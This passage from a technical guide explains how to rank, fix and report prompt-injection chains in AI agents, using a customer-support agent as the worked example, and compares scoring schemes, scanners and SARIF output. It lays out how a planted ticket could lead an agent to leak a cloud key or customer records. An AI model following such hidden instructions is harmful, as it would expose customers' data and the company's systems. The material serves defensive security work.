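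expected loss = *P*(hostile text arrives) × *P*(the model follows it) × *P*(the guards fail) × harm

Each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. If an attacker could file 200 tickets in the year, the second factor has to cover all 200 attempts. A configuration scan supplies only part of each factor:

| Factor | What the configuration shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text arrives | Who can write to each source | How many people will try |
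| The model follows it | Which models may read the text | How they would respond to a particular attacker |
| The guards fail | Which steps have guards, and what those guards enforce | How often a person approves a harmful call |
| Harm | Which records and actions are within reach | What their loss would cost the company and its customers |

In an example with invented figures, the support company expects a 50% chance of a hostile ticket this year and a 10% chance that the model follows it. No guard protects the customer records, and losing them would cost $2 million. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 × $2 million = $100,000.

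Losing the backups would cost $10 million, but the cloud account may reject the key from outside the company's network. The analyst hasn't checked this and guesses the key has a 10% chance of working. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × $10 million = $50,000, so the customer records rank first.

The first two factors are the same for both assets because the same ticket could lead the same model to either one. If the model followed hostile tickets 1% of the time instead of 10%, both losses would fall to a tenth and the order would stay the same. Injection success rates vary greatly with the attacker, so it is very useful that the analyst can often rank the chains within one agent without knowing the rate. Deciding whether to deploy the agent still depends on it. However, the rate may differ between chains, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

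The order depends on the guess about whether the cloud key works from outside. The two assets tie if the chance is 20%, and the expected loss from the backups is $500,000 if the key certainly works. The analyst can find out by checking the cloud account's rules, which is a better use of time than refining the other estimates.

Ranking chains by expected loss can also obscure the risk of a disaster. A 1% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected value as a certain loss of $100,000, but only the larger loss might close the company.

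### Scores with hand-set weights

Several published schemes use a score instead of probabilities and money. Dutta and Moharir score a whole agent out of 100, based on its autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its external exposure, how long it keeps memories, and weaknesses such as missing approvals or logs. The 13 open-source agents they scored averaged 53.5, and AutoGPT scored highest, at 71.0.

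Such a score is quick to calculate, and two reviewers with the same inventory will get the same result. A rise in the score can also alert a reviewer that someone has given the agent more power.

Dutta and Moharir then scored the same agents with a second formula that used different weights. The two rankings were similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the formulas gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", to only six of the 13 agents (46%). If a company refused to deploy any agent labelled "High", its decision could depend on which formula it used. Dutta and Moharir recommend using their score to decide what to review first, not to certify an agent. They compared neither formula with real attacks, so the correlation shows only that the two formulas rank the same records similarly.

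*MCP Pitfall Lab* allows a rough comparison with attacks. It calculates a server's risk as

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

Exposure is a weighted sum of the server's dangerous features, and control coverage is the share of that exposure that controls such as allow-lists and input checks address. The team set the weights by hand. It acknowledges this as a limitation and suggests calibrating them against measured attacks. It also attacked three workflows before and after adding controls to their servers:

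| Workflow | Residual risk | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 10.50 → 4.20 | 33.3% → 0% |
| Documents | 15.75 → 5.40 | 8.3% → 25.0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 19.67 → 8.68 | 75.0% → 50.0% |

After the changes, the document server's risk score fell by about two-thirds, but the success rate of attacks on it tripled. The team lists only 36 runs for each workflow, so the increase may be due to chance. Before the changes, the document server had a higher risk score than the email server, although attacks on email succeeded four times as often. Afterwards, the three workflows ranked in the same order by risk score and by success rate. The two measures don't have to match, because the risk score also reflects how much harm an attack could do. But these results give an operator little reason to trust small differences between scores.

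Control coverage also works like an average, and an attacker can use whatever the controls don't cover. If the support agent needed approval for every reply, its coverage would rise, but an attacker could still send the same data out through `fetch_url`.

Adding up ratings can hide serious findings too. *CART* (2026) describes a red-teaming system that rates each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, blast radius and reproducibility, converts its confidence in the finding to a similar scale, and takes a weighted average. With equal weights, these two failures tie:

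| Failure | Severity | Blast radius | Reproducibility | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial but certain | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Disastrous but doubtful | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

*CART* lets operators choose the weights and suggests that a company system might give more weight to blast radius. This would put the disastrous failure first, but the ranking would then depend on the operator's choice.

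*SkillVetBench* (2026) has a language model rate agent skills from 0 to 3 on several points, including how much danger a skill adds when combined with others. That added danger depends on which other skills and tools the agent has. For example, `query_crm` creates four data-theft chains in the support agent but none in an agent without an outbound tool.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of trust and authorization in agents, avoid averages by taking the highest of three ratings:

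*R* = max(*r*conf, *r*rev, *r*scope)

The ratings cover how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread, which the survey also calls the blast radius. The survey deliberately leaves out likelihood. Deleting the company's backups would reveal nothing to an attacker, but it would still rate high because it is hard to undo. The drawback is that an action with one top rating ranks no lower than an action with three.

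The survey then divides a trust score by this risk rating, which brings back the problem of hand-set numbers. In one case study, a phone agent trying to buy tickets clicked so fast that services froze users' accounts. The survey gives the agent trust ratings of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 and a risk rating of 0.9, so its score is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.2, well below the required 1.2. The 0.2 trust rating reflects the suspicious clicking, but the agent would fail even with a perfect 1.0 in its place, because its score would rise only to 1.0.

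Shi, Du and colleagues also argue that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance, because no program can determine for every possible agent whether it will take a forbidden action. This is a good reason to distrust precise predictions of what a model will do. But an analyst can still rate the harm that a configuration permits, because a scan treats every permitted action as possible.

### Where CVSS fits

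Most security teams already rank ordinary software flaws, and some will want to rank chains the same way. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a vulnerability a severity score from 0 to 10. The current version dates from November 2023, according to *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*, a page from the US National Vulnerability Database.

The base scores that NVD publishes describe the innate characteristics of a flaw, not its effect on a particular organisation. The security company Rapid7 (2023) warns against using the base score alone to assess risk. Each organisation has to add information about current threats and its own systems.

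A chain may contain no flaw to score, as in the GitHub exploit, where every tool worked as designed. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) also points out that CVSS doesn't capture how easily instructions can hijack an agent's skill or the added danger of combining skills.

CVSS addresses chains to some extent. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, which owns the standard, has a section on chaining vulnerabilities, and version 4.0 rates the impact on other systems separately from the impact on the vulnerable one. CVSS is a reasonable choice when a chain depends on a real flaw, such as the missing path check in Anthropic's Git server.

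OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has extended CVSS to agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates that version to 19 March 2026. Its formula is

AIVSS = (*C* + (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*C* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for agent characteristics such as autonomy, tools and memory. *T* ranges from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one that attackers already exploit. *M* ranges from 1 for weak or missing mitigations to 0.67 for strong ones.

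For example, a minor flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 in a powerful agent (*F* = 6.5, *T* = 0.97, *M* = 1) gets an AIVSS score of 7.1. OWASP recommends restricting the agent when it accounts for most of the score, because fixing the flaw alone would not reduce the risk much. This advice also suits chains.

The formula itself suits them less well. It starts from a CVSS score, so the analyst has to invent one for a chain without a flaw. It also can't show that a fix has removed a chain, because even the strongest mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which lowers a 9.0 only to 6.0. If the company revoked the cloud key, the chain to the backups would no longer exist, and the analyst should delete it from the list. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional, and warns users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent.

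### Where SSVC fits

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*.

CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, from the institute's centre for coordinating responses to vulnerabilities, explains the method. An organisation that runs vulnerable software considers whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much it could harm people or the organisation's mission. A decision tree turns the answers into one of four actions:

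- **Defer:** do nothing for now.
- **Scheduled:** fix it during regular maintenance.
- **Out-of-cycle:** fix it sooner than usual, with extra resources if necessary.
- **Immediate:** use all available resources, and stop normal operations if necessary.

An operator can use these four outcomes for chains, but the questions used to choose between them don't distinguish chains well. Any flaw with a well-known method of exploitation counts as having a public proof of concept, and that includes almost every chain that starts with a prompt injection.

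SSVC also lowers the exposure rating if an attack path has so many steps that an attacker couldn't reliably complete it. This makes sense for an intruder who has to break through a new defence at each step. A hijacked agent already has permission for every step, so the length of a chain is a much weaker reason to lower its rating.

The harm scale focuses on physical safety and whether the organisation can keep working. It rates financial losses that several people can't easily absorb as "negligible". If the support company's essential functions continued, the theft of 40,000 customer records could have a "low" human impact, the same rating as the theft of one.

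CERT/CC encourages organisations to build their own decision trees, but its *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* advises them to leave the existing definitions unchanged. An operator who wants different questions should therefore add them under new names. OWASP is working on an SSVC method for agents, intended for use alongside AIVSS.

### Ranking by harm first

An analyst can rank chains with three questions, using each later question only to break ties:

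| Question | Most urgent | Middle | Least urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the harm, and can anyone undo it? | Severe and permanent, such as the disclosure of many customers' data | Serious, but limited or reversible at a cost | Minor and easy to reverse |
| Who can plant the text? | Anyone | Customers or suppliers with an account | Staff only |
| Which guards are in the way? | None, or only a standing approval | An injection filter or a model trained to resist | A person who approves the exact content |

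The list leaves out any chain that an enforced limit blocks completely.

Harm comes first because the configuration shows what an attacker could reach, and the difference between one record and 40,000 matters even if other estimates are wrong. Guards come last because their strength is the hardest to measure and can change when the operator switches models. Disclosure of personal data counts as permanent because nobody can take back a copied record. The company can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone notices the theft.

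In the support agent, the customer records and the backups tie. Losing either would do severe and permanent harm, anyone can file a ticket, and no confirmed guard protects either one. The formula for expected loss put the records ahead, but only because of a guess about the cloud key. False internal notes rank last because staff can delete them. If the company adds the agent that reads the notes and issues refunds, false notes could lead to payments, and the analyst must rank them again.

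In a strict order like this, each question only breaks ties left by the earlier ones. A chain that only staff could start and that a person would have to approve would rank above an unguarded chain open to anyone if the first chain's harm were one level higher. An operator who trusts the staff might reasonably want the opposite. The analyst can sort the list again with "Who can plant the text?" first and mark any chains that move. In the support agent none do, because every chain starts with a ticket or a web page, which anyone can write.

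### Ranking the fixes

One configuration change can affect many chains, so a company doesn't fix them one at a time. In graph theory, a minimum cut is the smallest set of edges whose removal leaves no route between two points, or the set with the lowest total weight if the edges are weighted. An analyst can likewise look for the smallest set of tools whose removal breaks every chain.

No tool is in all eight of the support agent's chains, so the company would have to remove at least two. Three pairs would work:

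- `read_ticket` and `fetch_url`, which bring in all the outside text;
- `query_crm` and `read_file`, which read all the private data;
- `fetch_url` and `reply_to_ticket`, which send all the data out.

But each pair includes a tool the agent needs to read tickets, look up customers or reply to them. The smallest cut would therefore make the agent useless, and the company has to look for changes that reduce the damage while leaving the agent able to work:

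| Change | Chains left | What an attacker could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 40,000 records, the home directory and the backups |
| Limit `fetch_url` to trusted hosts | 2 | The same |
| Remove `read_file` | 4 | 40,000 records |
| Require approval for replies | 8, with a guard on 4 | The same as with no change |
| Limit `fetch_url` and remove `read_file` | 1 | 40,000 records |
| Make both changes and limit the CRM credential to the ticket's author | 1 | One record |

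Limiting `fetch_url` removes the most chains, but it doesn't put any asset out of reach. An attacker could still file a ticket and receive either the records or the files in the reply. Removing `read_file` breaks only four chains, yet it protects the home directory and the backups completely. Ranking fixes by the number of chains they remove would put these two in the wrong order.

The value of a fix also depends on what else the company changes. On its own, requiring approval for replies protects neither asset, because a hijacked agent can use `fetch_url` instead. If the company also limits `fetch_url`, both remaining chains end in a reply, so a person has to approve any data that leaves. The analyst should therefore compare combinations of fixes. With 30 possible fixes, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, few enough for a program to test them all.

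After the company limits `fetch_url` and removes `read_file`, one chain remains, in which the agent reads a ticket, looks up a customer and sends a reply. The company can't remove this chain because it is the agent's job, but it can limit the CRM credential to the ticket author's records. Without the first two changes, this limit would protect less data, because the backups might contain older copies of all 40,000 records.

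These results assume that outsiders can neither plant text on the trusted hosts nor read what the agent sends there. If they can do either, some or all of the six chains would return.

The order of the other fixes depends on the same guess about the cloud key. With a 10% chance that the key works from outside, and ignoring any customer records in the backups, limiting the CRM credential would prevent nearly all of a $100,000 expected loss, while removing `read_file` would prevent an expected loss of $50,000. If the chance is above 20%, removing `read_file` is worth more. Requiring reviewers to approve replies is even harder to value, because it depends on how many harmful ones they stop. With `fetch_url` already limited, approval would prevent almost all of the remaining loss if reviewers stopped 95% of harmful replies, but almost none if they approved 95% of them out of habit.

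If the agent can answer tickets without reading files or other customers' records, the company can make the first two fixes before deployment and doesn't need to rank them.

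## How should the results be reported to the people who decide?

After the analyst ranks the chains, other people usually decide what to do about them. A developer who may have to change the agent needs enough detail to check and fix each finding, while a manager who may have to approve its deployment needs to know what the company could lose and what would prevent the loss.

### What a finding should contain

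Each finding should cover one asset or one kind of damage and set out an example chain in order, with evidence for each step and the assumption it rests on. The complete finding below, for the customer-support agent, covers the four chains that use `read_file`. Its test results are invented.

| Step | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An outsider files a ticket containing instructions, and `read_ticket` brings them into the context | A test ticket from an outside address appeared in full in the tool's result | The live help desk accepts tickets from anyone |
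| 2. The agent opens the cloud key with `read_file` | A script using the agent's account opened a dummy file in the same folder | The live machine holds the same key |
| 3. The agent sends the key to the outsider with `reply_to_ticket` | The script sent a test code to the outside address | The live mail system doesn't block keys |
| 4. The outsider uses the key to copy the backups | The cloud account's permission list lets the key read the backup store | The account accepts the key from outside the company's network (not checked) |

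| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Worst outcome | An outsider copies everything in the company's backups, possibly including old customer records |
| Guards found | None enforced; the model may refuse the instructions |
| Smallest fix | Remove `read_file`, which breaks all four chains |
| Not examined | Whether the key can delete backups, what else the home directory's files unlock, and whether this model would follow such a ticket |
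| Scan | Date, scanner version and configuration checksum |

Showing the evidence beside each finding lets the developer check it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes a scanner that reported a skill's use of Bash, a command-line program, as undeclared, although the skill explicitly permitted it. A developer who saw that permission beside the finding would notice the mistake.

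Evidence also helps readers tell theft from normal work. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for research agents, reports that three scanner rules regularly raised false alarms when a skill read its own API key and called its own service. If a finding mentions only a credential and a network request, readers can't tell this from theft, so the finding should also give the destination. A fourth rule with "exfiltration" in its name had found a real problem, so the maintainers could not dismiss every finding of this kind.

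The assumptions show what to check next. For example, if the cloud account rejects the key when it is used from outside, the chain stops after step 3, and the worst outcome is only the loss of the home directory's contents. If a step rests only on a "may" link from a code analyser, that belongs in the assumption column.

For the manager who approves deployment, two sentences are enough:

> The support agent's current configuration would let anyone who files a ticket obtain a key that may open the company's backups, if the language model follows instructions hidden in the ticket. We recommend removing the agent's ability to read files before deployment, which would close this route and still let the agent answer tickets.

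The manager also needs a similar summary of the finding about customer records, because someone who read only about the backups might approve an agent that still exposes all 40,000 records.

### Choosing the words

"The configuration permits" describes what the agent's tools and credentials allow. "The agent will" predicts what the model will do, which a scan can't establish. The wording should match the evidence, as in these examples with invented figures:

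| What the analyst knows | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The scan found a chain | "The configuration permits an outsider's ticket to expose customer records." |
| A script completed the chain | "A script with the agent's account and guards completed every step." |
| An attack worked | "The model followed the chain in 3 of 20 attempts." |
| The attacks failed | "The model did not follow these instructions in 20 attempts." |
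| The scan found no chain | "No chain found in what was scanned", followed by a list of what was left out |
| The scan did not finish | "Not assessed" |

None of these results justifies calling a configuration "safe". *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners, mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard, on 120 malicious servers generated for the test, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. Both scanners had limited success at detecting them, so a clean result from either is weak evidence that a server is harmless.

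A clean result may even come from a scan that crashed. *mcp-triage* is an open-source scanner for MCP servers, and its developers discovered that the program they used to survey public servers had recorded crashed scans as "0 findings".

People can also reject a correct finding because it is poorly worded. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes a check for function calls with too many arguments. About once a week, a developer reported that the check was wrong. It was right every time, but the developers didn't realise that the function accepted only `%s` as a placeholder. The complaints stopped after the team added this to the check's message.

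### Letter grades and single scores

*trustmcp*, an open-source scanner for MCP servers, combines its findings into a grade from A to F. Its sample output shows 12 findings, a score of 45/100 and a grade of F.

A grade is quick to read and makes many servers easy to compare. A developer choosing between two calendar servers may have no time to study both reports, and a drop from B to D after an update is a good reason to investigate. trustmcp can also check a package before installation and put a reason beside the grade, as in "Grade D. Do not install without reviewing tools/exec.py:44 first." This is much more useful than the letter alone because it shows the developer where to look.

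A grade doesn't show what the scanner examined. The free version of trustmcp scans each server separately, and its developer plans to add detection of flows between servers in a paid version. A server that reads files and another that sends web requests could both get an A, even though an attacker might be able to steal data through an agent connected to both. trustmcp's documentation mentions this limit, but someone who sees only the two grades won't know about it.

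The grade also doesn't show how often the scanner is wrong. In the developer's test on ten deliberately vulnerable servers, trustmcp fully detected six of the problems, partly detected one and missed three. On the versions that the benchmark deploys in containers, it detected four and missed six. It raised no false alarms on three clean servers, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 63%. The developer describes the confidence value attached to each finding as a rule of thumb, not a measured error rate.

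Other scanners use the same letters differently. In mcp-triage, an A means no findings, B and C mean medium-severity findings, and D and F mean high-severity ones. SpiderRating, a site that grades MCP servers, bases 38% of its score on the quality of a server's descriptions, 34% on security and 28% on metadata, and also applies some fixed limits. Unless one of those limits applies, a server that gains ten points for its descriptions and loses ten for security scores slightly higher overall.

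SpiderRating reports that a manual review of its F grades raised 16 of them (14%) to a B, C or D and confirmed the other 98. The review covered only servers with an F, so it doesn't show how many dangerous servers had received a good grade.

Scanners that only pass or fail a skill also give conflicting results. *Context Matters* (2026) found that Cisco's skill scanner failed 16.74% of skills, a significantly lower share than another approach did, and concluded that how secure skills appear depends strongly on the choice of scanner. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared a skill registry's verdicts with the results of three scanners and found disagreement.

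A severity cut-off can hide findings that the scanner did make. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* lists the reasons skill-scanner missed malicious skills. Scanner findings graded too low in severity accounted for 134 of 566 misses in one set of results and 119 of 200 in another.

The risk is greater when a program acts on the grade without a person reading the findings. ToolTrust, a scanner from AgentSafe-AI, grades each tool and converts the grade into a decision to allow the tool, require approval or block it. Because it grades tools one at a time, it could allow every tool in a dangerous chain.

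Grades are therefore reasonable for deciding which servers to examine first, provided they come from the same version of the same scanner. They are a poor basis for approving an agent. If a company insists on a single label, it should reflect the worst harm still possible, with the unscanned parts listed beside it.

### Why developers ignore warnings

Research on ordinary software shows that developers often don't act on findings, even correct ones. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers. All 20 thought static analysis tools were useful, but 19 had trouble understanding the results. They often couldn't tell what the problem was, why it mattered or what to do instead. Fourteen complained about how the tools presented their output, including long lists and false alarms. The sample was small,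 and 16 of the 20 worked at one large company.

Google had similar problems with FindBugs, a program that looks for mistakes in Java code. In 2006 it put the results on a central dashboard, which few engineers visited because it was outside their normal work. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

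Google later had more success showing results during code review, before a change is merged. It counts a finding as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no useful action, even if the finding is correct. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and Google disables a check if its "Not useful" ratio exceeds 10%. The 10% limit was somewhat arbitrary at first, but developers seemed satisfied with it. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

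Two of these lessons apply well to agents. Findings should appear while someone is changing the configuration, and each should include a fix. A developer who has just added an outbound tool still remembers why and can remove it before anyone relies on it.

The 10% limit is harder to apply. Chain searches over-approximate on purpose, and a developer may dismiss a chain because no attacker has used it yet. If the analyst removed every type of finding that developers tend to ignore, the scan could miss real chains. It is better to keep the search broad and give people less to read by grouping chains and testing their steps first. Similarly, Google runs some security and privacy checks on the whole codebase and has specialists review the results before anyone else deals with them.

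The fixes differ too. Many of Google's checks come with a correction that a developer can apply with one click. Removing a tool from an agent may take away something its users want, so the decision may belong to a manager.

There seems to be no published study of how developers respond to agent scanners. The closest evidence is a user study in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), in which nine participants (45%) admitted that they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after first using MCP. Five habitually turned on automatic approval. Those warnings came from running agents and interrupted a task, so people may treat a report before deployment differently. But the result is a good reason not to send developers the same warning repeatedly.

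### Reporting only what changed

A team can avoid repetition by scanning after every configuration change and reporting only the difference in findings. mcp-triage does this with a baseline, a file that records existing findings. Later scans fail only if they produce a new finding at or above a chosen severity. The team has to review the original findings separately, or the baseline will hide them.

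The scanner still has to search the whole graph each time to find chains, because a new tool may complete a chain with old ones. It should then compare the assets within reach with those from the previous scan, since a new outbound tool can add many chains without exposing anything new. If the support company adds the agent that reads internal notes and issues refunds, the report needs only one new finding, that an outsider's ticket could now lead to a refund.

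The comparison must also cover credentials and guards. If someone expands the CRM credential's access from one customer's record to all 40,000, the chain still uses the same three tools, so a scanner that compares only lists of tools would report no change. Such a change may not alter the agent's files, so the team needs regular scans as well as scans after each edit.

### Recording accepted risks

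A company sometimes decides to keep a chain because the agent needs it. Developers interviewed by Johnson and colleagues wanted a better way to handle such cases than switching off a warning. One worried that he would forget to turn it back on. Another wanted to record that a warning "isn't a problem now" but could become one under certain conditions.

An accepted risk therefore needs an owner, a reason, an expiry date and the conditions that would reopen it. For the support agent's last remaining chain, the record might be:

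| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A hijacked agent could disclose the ticket author's own record |
| Reason | The agent has to look up customers and reply to them |
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Expires | 31 March 2027 |
| Review sooner if | The credential opens more records, or the agent gains a tool or shared memory |

The owner should have the authority to accept the loss, which the analyst usually lacks. When the record expires, the finding returns to the report until someone renews the decision.

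The company should keep these records outside the code it scans. Both trustmcp and mcp-triage let a developer hide a finding with a comment on the relevant line. This is convenient in the developer's own code, but the author of a malicious server could add the same kind of comment. When scanning someone else's server, the analyst should search for such comments and review the findings they hide.

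### Using SARIF

Results also need a format that other programs can read. The Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF), an OASIS standard, lets a team combine results from different analysis tools. Both trustmcp and mcp-triage can output results in this format.

SARIF has fields for most parts of a finding, but a program that reads the file may not use them all. GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* lists the fields that GitHub uses to display alerts:

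| Part of the finding | SARIF field | Used by GitHub? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | `message` | Yes, but only the first sentence appears where space is short |
| Steps of the chain | `codeFlows` | Yes |
| Graph of the agent | `graphs` | No |
| Accepted risk | `suppressions` | No |
| New or existing finding | `baselineState` | No, GitHub compares fingerprints instead |

The team should state the worst outcome in the first sentence of its message to the decision-makers, followed by the smallest fix and anything the analysis did not examine. SARIF's `suppressions` field can hold a justification but has no dedicated place for an owner or expiry date, so the team needs a separate record of accepted risks.

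GitHub displays an alert only if it has at least one file location, and marks only the file in the first location. In a pull request, the alert appears only if all the lines it identifies are part of the change. If a developer adds the refund agent and the alert points to the old line for `read_ticket`, nobody will see it in the pull request's check results. The alert should point to the new agent's entry, with the rest of the chain in `codeFlows`.

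A finding about an account's role in a remote service doesn't correspond to a line in any file, so the analyst can attach it to the server's entry in the settings file. A server that the scanner couldn't assess needs a "not assessed" result, because an empty list of results looks the same as a successful scan that found nothing.

### Protecting the report

A report should identify a credential by its type, owner and location, but never include its value. *SARIF Integration*, the documentation for the code scanner pydepgate, notes that SARIF files end up in build logs, code-scanning pages and downloads. pydepgate therefore omits command lines, web addresses and the malicious content it detects.

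Leaving malicious content out of a report matters especially for prompt injection, because if the report quotes a hidden instruction in full and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the findings, the instruction enters that agent's context. The report can give the file, line number and checksum instead, and the analyst can keep the original text somewhere agents can't read.

File paths can also reveal a computer's name or a user's account name. Larry Golding noted on the SARIF committee's mailing list that these are most likely to appear at the beginning of the path. SARIF lets a scanner store that part separately and remove it before sharing the file.

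Even if it contains no secrets, the finding about the backups is close to instructions for stealing them. The developers who will fix the problem need the full version to check and repair the chain. The manager can work from the summary and ask for more detail. Neither version should appear in a public build log.

The agent should not have access to the report. If the analyst saved it in the support agent's home directory, an attacker could use `read_file` to get a list of the agent's other weaknesses. The same applies to a report in a private repository that a coding agent can open. The next scan should treat the report as sensitive data and check whether any chain reaches it.
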